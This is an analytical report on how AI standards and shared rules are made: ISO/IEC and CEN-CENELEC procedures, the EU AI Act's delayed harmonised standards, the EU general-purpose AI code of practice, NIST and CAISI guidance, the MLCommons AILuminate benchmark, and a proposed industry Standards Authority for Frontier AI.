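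Several panels with different tasks seem better than one, provided they can exchange evidence, which is currently difficult. Of the three panels, only the EU's experts can get a regulator to demand a company's documents, but confidentiality rules stop them from passing those documents to the people who write the global reports. They could still publish opinions with the trade secrets removed. If they reported only that a company's private test results were worse than its public ones, both of the other panels could use that information.

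## How formal standards bodies write AI standards

Formal standards bodies write the requirements that auditors check companies against. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produce international AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 1/SC 42. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have their own joint committee, JTC 21, whose standards can acquire legal effect. Both committees work by consensus, which usually takes years. In July 2026 the EU postponed part of its AI Act, partly because JTC 21's standards weren't ready.

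### From proposal to international standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, not companies. Under the ISO/IEC (2026) committee rules, a national body can join a committee as a participating member, which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observer, which may attend and comment. An engineer at an AI company who wants to help write a standard therefore needs a national body or a recognised partner organisation to appoint them to the working group that drafts it. Experts from national bodies act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent their country. An outsider with useful knowledge can attend as a guest, but normally for no more than two meetings.

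In May 2026 ISO (2026) told its members about stricter time limits, which took effect on 5 October. A project now goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Time limit or majority |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary work | Members explore an idea | ISO cancels it after 24 months without progress |
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, which the committee can shorten to 8 |
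| Drafting | A working group writes the text | Consensus within the group |
| Committee draft | Members comment until the committee reaches consensus | No separate limit |
| Draft International Standard | Every national body may vote and comment | 75% of votes cast, usually within 12 weeks |
| Final draft | Every national body may vote again | 75% of votes cast, usually within 8 weeks |

Consensus here means that nobody maintains a serious objection, which is less demanding than unanimity. An ISO bulletin (2026) gives a threshold of 75% for both of the last two votes, and abstentions are not counted. ISO cancels any project that isn't approved within 36 months, though one extension of up to 12 months is possible. An idea could spend at most two years as preliminary work and four as a project, but a committee that agrees early can finish much sooner.

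Every country has one vote in the final ballot, so a small country with a single part-time expert has as much say at that stage as the United States. But by then the working group has settled most of the wording, and a country that sent no experts to the group can do little except vote no and explain why.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, the joint committee's standard for managing AI within an organisation, went through this process before the new limits. Public comment on the draft closed in Britain on 2 January 2023, according to the AI Standards Hub, a UK website about AI standards. ISO/IEC released the final draft, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), on 22 September and published the finished standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) on 18 December.

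These last stages alone took almost a year. Time horizons would grow about ninefold in that period at METR's November 2026 doubling time. ChatGPT had been public for about five weeks when the British comments closed, so the committee had written most of the text before many people had used a general-purpose chatbot.

The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size. It requires a management system, which is a set of policies, responsibilities and routines that the organisation keeps improving. Managers have to write an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, decide who is responsible for what, keep records, audit their own work and correct what goes wrong. An outside certifier can check that they do all this.

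ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure how dangerous a model is. Suppose two AI companies are both certified under it. One tests every new model for help with biological weapons and delays the release if the results are bad. The other has a documented risk assessment that rates such misuse as unlikely, and runs no test. A good auditor might question the second company's reasoning, but the standard contains no test or pass mark to settle the question. Ziosi and colleagues list ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that mainly address narrow AI, along with ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks.

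A certificate shows that somebody is responsible for AI risks and that records exist. Both would help investigators after an incident. AISI's experience in July, when a test still relied on safety assumptions made for weaker models, suggests that regular reviews of old decisions are also worth requiring.

### How a European standard gets legal effect

If the EU has cited a European standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the law. In its 2025 request for AI standards, the European Commission specifies that this presumption covers only the requirements the standard deals with, so a company with a perfect quality management system could still break the rules on cybersecurity.

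The European Commission described the route in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
2. Experts draft the standards, in this case in JTC 21. The Commission has seven officials registered as observers there, who explain the Act and warn about problems but do not vote or draft.
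3. The national standards bodies open the draft to public comment, a step known as the enquiry. A formal vote of the members normally follows.
4. The Commission checks the result against the law. Among other things, the text has to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests have to be reproducible.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, which gives it legal effect. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

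The Commission considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It decided against this, finding "foundational differences" in what the two texts mean by risk and in what their management systems are for. A company could manage the risks to its own objectives very well and still treat job applicants unfairly, which is the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent. ISO/IEC 42001 has since become a European standard, and Slovenia published its edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2026), in May, but following it does not give a company a presumption of compliance with the Act.

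### Missed deadlines and a new timetable

The Commission requested the standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. A revised request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August 2025, and they missed that too, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

That autumn, the two bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures". A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive those drafts for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, a draft could skip the formal vote. The aim was to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

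When a draft skips the vote, the committee leaves the comments from the enquiry for the next version. If a patients' group pointed out during the enquiry that a requirement was too weak, the weak text could still be published and gain legal effect. CEN and CENELEC promised to start on the next version immediately, but it would have to go through the process again.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to finish. It still went through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that it took legal effect on 14 October. It took effect about 41 months after the first request. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in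 the Spotlight* (2026) said the standard "changes everything" and called it harmonised, but companies gained a presumption of compliance only when the Commission cited it in October.

Other drafts are further behind. The catalogue entries for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), *prEN 18282* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026) give the planned and actual start of each enquiry. The entry for its *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives only the actual month.

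| Standard | Subject | Enquiry opened | Days late | Legal effect or listed publication date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 30 October 2025 | 50 | In effect since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 7 May 2026 | 253 | Publication in January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 28 May 2026 | 470 | Publication in May 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | May 2026 | Not listed | No date listed |

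The listed dates for the cybersecurity and logging standards are already later than the target of late 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. The published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard for the skills of professional AI ethicists, but as of October only EN 18286 gave those who follow it a presumption of complying with the AI Act.

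The European Union's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 24 July it published the Digital Omnibus, which moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. Its stated reasons include delays in writing the standards and in appointing national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so if the remaining draft standards are delayed again, companies will have to comply without them or hope for another postponement.

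The schedule has little slack. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If CEN and CENELEC publish the logging standard in May 2027 as planned, and the Commission takes as long to cite it, companies will have about three months to adapt before the first new deadline. The Omnibus also calls for further standards to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and older product laws, such as those for medical devices. These are supposed to build on the AI standards that the Commission has already cited, so work on them can't progress much until JTC 21 finishes its own.

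The standards are for high-risk systems, so they do not directly cover frontier AI models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers of those models to the code of practice, which gives no presumption of compliance.

### Workshops and shorter documents

Standards bodies can also bring people together long before there is a standard to vote on. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, held workshops on AI in 2025 at which researchers described new risks to an audience that included people who write standards. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports that a group from Berkeley presented its research on the trustworthiness of large language models and ways to attack them. Participants noted that scientific communities need to share lessons and good practice as agents become more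 capable.

TNO, a Dutch national research organisation that works with government bodies and NATO partners, said it had found few openly available tools for assessing the security of AI systems. It was building an assessment framework for the Dutch government and asked others to create and share open tools. Another speaker, from Atlas Computing, proposed AI chips with built-in safety controls. Several countries could update the controls' rules together through a secure channel, without replacing the hardware.

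The participants agreed that testing methods need better international cooperation. It is unclear whether ITU started a formal project as a result. A call to share lessons is not enough to start a work item, which needs a defined scope, people to write it and members willing to support it. TNO's request could have led to one, for example on a common format for reporting attacks on language models. Even if no standard follows, the workshops were useful because they let security researchers describe attacks to standards writers without waiting for a ballot.

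ETSI, the third recognised European body, drafted a document on AI security more quickly. In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI. ETSI turned it into a technical specification, which needs less approval than a full European standard, and published it that April. The specification sets out basic security requirements for an AI system from design to retirement. The whole job took longer than three months, because ETSI started with a text that the government had already consulted on. Still, the case suggests that a standards body can move fast when someone else has already resolved most of the disagreements. ETSI also did not have to satisfy the Commission's checks, because following the specification gives no presumption of complying with the AI Act.

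### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to disclose who the experts work for, which clients the consultants among them represent, and what happens in meetings.

The Commission replied that it has no official statistics on who takes part. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire indicating that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This doesn't settle the complaint, because the results depend on who answers and how they describe themselves, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The full results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows only which national body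 appointed each expert, not who employs them. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, since a company can pay someone to work on a draft for months while a charity's only expert may have time to read it once.

The Commission rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, which would exclude employees of AI providers. It argues that industry should have a central role because companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. Those are good reasons to let these employees take part, but weak reasons to hide who they are. JTC 21 could let a company's engineers draft a standard and still publish the company's name. Its current code of conduct normally bars participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation when they pass on what they heard in a meeting.

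Whether the public should have access to drafts is a harder question. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission reads this as covering only standards it has already cited, and says that releasing earlier documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from selling standards. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court had not decided whether agendas, minutes and lists of participants should be public. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She acknowledged that the Commission reviews the standards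 properly and is working to involve civil society, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The decision came 16 months after the complaint, when EN 18286 was already in effect.

Cost keeps people out as well. The procedural rules of ISO/IEC count travel and experts' time among the costs of a standard, and tell committees to look for ways to let people join remotely. The EU pays four organisations to represent groups that could not otherwise afford to take part. Their average annual grants cover all kinds of standards, not only those for AI:

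| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 |

The money has had some effect. SBS leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly monitors the AI work. The Commission's own evaluation found that the grants cover most of these organisations' costs, but long projects, the cost of participation and a shortage of skills still hold them back.

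JTC 21 has also had a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, chaired by an ETUC representative. The group ran the questionnaire, proposed improvements and helps produce a public newsletter with about 500 subscribers. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential, so it can include little about the drafts and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

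Poorer countries face similar problems in ISO and IEC. If a participating member misses two committee meetings in a row and has no experts in the work, it gets a reminder, and if it stays inactive it becomes an observer. It can still vote on the last two drafts but not within the committee, where members decide what to work on. The rule stops absent members from holding up business, but it will tend to affect countries with few AI specialists and little money to pay them. ISO has a "twinning" scheme that pairs less experienced national bodies with established ones, and its new rules encourage committees to consider chairs from other countries. Paying experts for their time would probably help more, since a country with nobody to send to a working group gains little from being eligible to provide a chair.

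### Whether consensus is too slow for AI

Critics of formal standards argue that AI changes too fast for committees that need years to agree. Ziosi and colleagues support part of this argument, finding that there is no stable scientific consensus about frontier AI and that some new safety practices fit badly with established risk management or may undermine it. If a committee wrote today's tests into a standard, companies could still be running them long after researchers had found better ones.

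Defenders reply that a standard can leave out the parts that change. It could require a company to test each new model before release, record how many attempts and how much computing power the testers allowed, have someone outside the product team review the results, and test again after a major update. These requirements would have been sensible in 2023 and probably still will be in 2030. The standard would then refer to a collection of tests that a national AI institute maintains. If the institute found a faulty puzzle, like those in the joint exercise on agents, it could replace it within days without a vote in dozens of countries.

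The division works well for voluntary standards but is harder to use when a standard has legal effect. If a harmonised standard refers to a particular version of a test, the test becomes outdated along with the standard. If it refers to whichever version is current, the institute can change what the law accepts as compliance without the Commission's review. A vague instruction to use "suitable tests" would avoid both problems, but companies could then choose the easiest test, and the text might fail the Commission's check for arbitrary choices. The Commission could perhaps approve a separate list of tests and update it every few months without changing the standard.

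ISO's new maintenance rules offer some help. From May 2027, each published document will have a "stability date" instead of the current systematic review, and its committee will decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. A committee could put test methods in a separate document with an early date and leave the management requirements unchanged for longer.

Agreement can still be slow when a standard leaves out the tests, though. EN 18286 is mostly about how a company organises its work, and it took 41 months. When about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025, their main concerns were how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover, rather than rapid progress in AI. Such problems come up in any large drafting project, and earlier legal advice or more paid editors might have shortened the delay.

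A standard on record-keeping is still useful if it is published late, but a list of dangerous capabilities may by then describe models that nobody uses any more. Committees would therefore do best to concentrate on definitions, records and responsibilities, and leave test questions and pass marks to organisations that can change them in weeks.

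## Faster routes to shared rules: codes, draft guidance and an industry authority

Governments and companies have tried three ways to set common practice for frontier AI without waiting for a formal standard. The European Union had independent experts write a code of practice, a detailed set of commitments that shows companies how to meet a legal duty. In the United States, NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, publish draft guidance that anyone can comment on. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would write rules for companies like themselves.

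| | EU code of practice | NIST and CAISI guidance | SAFA (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | 13 independent experts | Government staff | So far, a working group set up by the three companies |
| Who comments | About 1,000 participants | Anyone | Not announced |
| Time taken | About 10 months | About 6 months from one draft to the next, in one case | The companies hope to launch it 5 to 8 months after the first public proposal |
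| How it is revised | The AI Office encourages revisions, with no fixed date | NIST issues a new draft | Not announced |
| Force | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the law | None of its own | Whatever the members agree to |

All three routes are much quicker than the 41 months the EU's quality management standard took to come into effect, mainly because fewer people have to agree to the text, but those left out then have more reason to complain about it.

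### How experts wrote the EU code

The European Commission appointed the 13 experts in September 2024 to chair four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with assessing severe risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them within a company. The first draft came out on 14 November and the second 35 days later, on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The participants included AI companies, academics, campaign groups and representatives of member states. They had until 30 March 2025 to send written comments on the third draft through a survey, as the chairs explain in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

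Participants in the EU code's drafting could comment but had no vote. The chairs could consider a serious objection, reject it and move on to the next draft, whereas in a formal standards committee such an objection can hold up a text until it is resolved. The chairs still missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission received the final version on 10 July, 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply.

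The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk. The safety chapter includes the deadlines for reporting incidents, but it mostly tells companies what they have to decide and write down, and leaves the details to them. Under Commitment 8, for example, a company has to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work of managing them, and checking independently that this work is done properly. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

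A commitment like this is quick to write but can be hard to apply. For example, a company might need to know whether the same executive can be responsible for both launching a model and managing its risks. On 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code was finished, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of Commitment 8 with a detailed checklist. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because companies most needed clarification there. Some of the time the experts saved in drafting has therefore gone into interpretation, although companies had a text to work from in the meantime.

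### Who signed and who did not

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with much smaller European firms. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. None of the six Chinese companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September is on the list.

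Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the Act. According to the Commission, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. A company that refuses can write its own safety procedures and defend them to the AI Office, which is presumably easier for Meta than for a start-up with few lawyers. The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. That should help when a commitment is vague, but companies outside the taskforce will have less influence on how the AI Office interprets the code.

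### Complaints about influence and exclusion

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused technology companies of weakening the rules for the most advanced models. Euronews (2025) reports that they found the companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had more access to the drafters than other participants. The groups relied on interviews and lobbying documents. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* cites one of these documents, a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government also wrote to the Commission objecting to the code.

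Some participants agreed that the process was unfair. The European Writers' Council called it flawed and favourable to the AI industry in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reports that in June the same two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest at the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Near the end of the process, Nemitz and Oueslati complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access.

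The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the process very differently, emphasising that the drafters were independent and that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including small companies, copyright holders, safety experts and civil society. The Commission had openly held separate workshops for AI companies because only they could explain whether they could carry out a proposed test, or how long it would take.

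According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, industry groups mostly thought the result too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had conceded too much to the companies. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the experts found a fair balance, because a company may complain about a text it has already weakened in the hope of weakening it further. The number of participants is also poor evidence of fairness, as it is for JTC 21. The Commission could have answered much of the criticism, with little delay to the drafting, by publishing a record of each meeting with a company and the changes that followed.

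### Correcting a mistake in the code

A dispute over energy use shows how hard it can be to change one clause of the code. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume. A member of the European Parliament noticed that the code seemed to exempt providers in some circumstances, and asked the Commission to bring it into line with the Act. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026).

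The Commission has some reason not to rewrite a text whose authority comes partly from its independent authors, but those authors had finished their work. The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage revisions, especially as formal standards appear, but sets no date for them. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a way to help companies comply while other bodies develop technical standards. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for these models, so the temporary text may have to last for years. A small standing group of drafters that could correct individual clauses would reduce this problem.

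### The code since enforcement began

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, it also opened channels for public complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on another developer's model and think that developer has broken the rules.

Later that month, in its first formal requests, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one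 and fine the company if it ignores that too.

The code helps here even though it is voluntary. A company that has followed it should already have most of the answers in writing, and officials can compare one company's answers with another's. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, says the AI Office was very cooperative before August and now expects providers to have either signed the code or met its three chapters in another way. In practice, then, even a company that hasn't signed will find the code hard to ignore.

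The Commission has sounded tougher since OpenAI's agents caused several incidents over the summer. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents before.

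According to Uuk, the civil society groups that urged EU leaders in November to enforce the rules fully also pointed to a more basic weakness, which is that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about matters such as computing power and test results. Without that capacity, a company could follow every procedure in the code and still mislead the AI Office about what its tests found.

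### American guidance and public comment

NIST's guidance has no comparable law behind it. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST staff write a draft and publish it for comment, then decide what to change. Companies can ignore the final guidance, but a government agency could later require it in a contract, or another body could adopt it.

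In 2025 NIST also began a "zero drafts" project, in which it collects views from the public, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards organisation as a starting point. The first subjects include how to document AI models and datasets, and how to test AI systems. People who cannot afford to join a committee can influence the text before the committee sees it. The committee can rewrite everything and must still hold its usual votes, so a zero draft mainly shortens the early stages. ETSI's quick work on AI security suggests that this can save a lot of time.

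Public comments have changed the substance of NIST's guidance. In July 2024, NIST published draft guidelines on preventing people from misusing powerful models, for instance to make weapons. The draft mostly addressed the companies that develop models. Commenters pointed to the other businesses involved, and the second draft, published in January 2025, gave more attention to the rest of the supply chain. This was an improvement, because a developer may not know what happens to a model after another company has adapted it and put it into a product. The revision took about six months, which is quick for a government agency, but METR's time horizons would roughly triple in that time at the November 2026 rate.

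In December 2025, CAISI discussed automated benchmark evaluations in San Diego with other governments' institutes, companies and technical organisations. NIST says the points the institutes agreed on reflect much of CAISI's own work. CAISI's draft on the subject was open for public comment in February 2026. The draft reached nine other members of the International Network within about six months, through the network's July guidance, although none of them has to follow it.

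CAISI also asked the public in January 2026 for information about the security risks of AI agents and ways to reduce them. In February it started an initiative on agent standards, which is meant to let agents from different companies work together securely and let other systems tell which agent is acting and on whose behalf. If a website could reliably identify an agent and its owner, the victim of an incident like the Medicare breach could learn about it from its own records instead of waiting for an email.

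American guidance is vulnerable because it depends on CAISI, which has lost directors, standing and part of its public role this year. Even a technically good draft can have little effect if companies doubt that the agency will be around to revise it.

### A shared benchmark from MLCommons

Companies and academics can also set common practice by building a test together. MLCommons is a non-profit consortium of technology companies and universities, known for benchmarks that compare the speed of AI hardware. In April 2024 one of its working groups published a trial version of a safety benchmark for chatbots, with about 43,000 prompts in seven categories of harm. The full version, AILuminate, followed that December with 12 categories, including violent crime, suicide and self-harm, weapons of mass destruction, privacy and hate.

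AILuminate has 24,000 prompts. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret so that companies can't train their models to pass. AI judges mark each answer as acceptable or not, and the system gets one of five grades. Most of these depend on how it compares with a reference score, based on openly available models:

| Grade | Share of unacceptable answers | If the reference score is 2% |
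|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference | Below 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference | Above 6% |

The 2% is only an illustration. To be rated excellent, a system would have to give fewer than 12 unacceptable answers to the 12,000 secret prompts.

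Buyers can easily understand a grade, and because the grades are relative, MLCommons can raise its expectations by choosing better reference models. But "good" then means about as safe as similar products, which may not be safe enough for a children's app. AILuminate also began as a test of single replies in conversation, so it measures much less of what matters for an agent, which can do harm over hundreds of steps without writing anything offensive. In the national institutes' joint exercise, AI judges were often too lenient with agents, which suggests that extending automatic marking to them will be difficult.

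MLCommons shows that competitors can share the cost of a test without any of them controlling the secret questions. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) suggest in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that AI companies could pay for common testing tools through a similar body. Results from different evaluators would then be comparable.

### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful institution. In Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the United States would set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. AI companies would provide most of the money. The body would work as follows:

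1. It chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, wherever it comes from and whether or not anyone can download it.
2. Developers voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. It updates the tests regularly, perhaps every three months.
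4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a legal condition of release in the United States.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that independent members should hold a majority on its board, and that the body should ideally be running before the end of the year. In June, the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure to follow. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call".

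Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the heads of the technology companies Block and Box endorsed the idea. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, modelled on the US aviation regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a federal agency that could block model releases from its first day.

The public-private version stalled within weeks. The White House considered it and drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI rules, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the order lacked support inside the administration. 李 reports that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more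 involved.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, there was no public sign that SAFA had launched.

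According to 李, SAFA would have four main tasks:

- Support outside testing of models before release.
- Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Specify how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made.
- Set qualifications for independent auditors.

Much else was undecided in September, including who could join and whether SAFA would run tests itself. Some members of the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted SAFA to add to its work, but they had not settled how the two would divide it. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, though the group had not yet contacted everyone on its list. Barnes has more experience of outside reviews than almost anyone, but if SAFA also decided which auditors were qualified, she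 would be advising the body that judged METR and its competitors.

Even if SAFA launches on schedule, it will probably not have defined who counts as a qualified auditor before the White House accord's deadline for hiring one.

### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, watches the markets for manipulation and licenses the people who work in them, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It is a private body funded by its members' fees, but it gets its authority from federal law and from its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

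| | FINRA | SAFA, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Registered with the SEC under federal securities law | None |
| Membership | In general, firms that trade securities for the public must join | Undecided |
| New rules | Most need the SEC's approval | No government approval |
| Penalties | Can fine, suspend or expel members, who can appeal to the SEC | Not announced |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry representatives | Undecided |

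FINRA can enforce rules its members dislike because a brokerage firm it expels generally loses the right to do business with the public. An AI company that left SAFA after a bad test result would face some embarrassment but could keep selling its model, so SAFA would depend on each company continuing to find membership worthwhile.

Supervision also protects the industry's competitors and customers. The SEC can reject a FINRA rule that serves the large firms at everyone else's expense, and can overturn an unfair penalty. American courts have also held that the SEC's oversight can protect a self-regulator's rules from competition law. SAFA would not have this protection. Its members could agree on a common form for incident reports with little risk, but if they jointly delayed their models, they could face the lawsuits that have already made AI companies cautious about sharing warnings.

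An AI authority modelled on FINRA would still leave some problems unsolved. Nguyen and colleagues point out that FINRA's inspections have never produced national security secrets, whereas tests of frontier models soon would. A body with early access to every company's models would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that American allies would accept an industry-funded American organisation as a judge of international standards. And FINRA can check a broker's accounts against settled rules, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether a frontier model is safe.

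### Entry barriers and the case for starting early

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Gomez as saying that everyone agrees AI needs rules and that the dispute is over who writes them. Cohere signed the EU code, which supports his account.

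Rules can keep out competitors without mentioning them. Suppose SAFA required developers to be able to cut off any user who misused a model. Google and OpenAI can do this because their models run on computers they control, but a developer that lets people download its model can't, however careful it is. Requiring a large internal safety team would also take up a far greater share of a start-up's budget than of a large company's. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would help students and small firms. But a start-up would face the full cost as soon as its model became good enough to compete with the companies that wrote the rules. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later.

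This danger would be limited at first because SAFA would have no legal power to stop anyone from selling a model. It would grow if large customers, insurers or governments began to demand SAFA's approval. Companies outside SAFA would then have to follow rules they had no part in writing, and no government regulator like the SEC would hear their complaints.

The case for starting anyway is that Congress and the standards bodies are slow, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on an incident form or a minimum record of each test within weeks. If Congress later set up a proper regulator, the regulator could take over rules that companies had already tried. All three companies have signed the EU code, so they could start from a text that 1,000 people have commented on.

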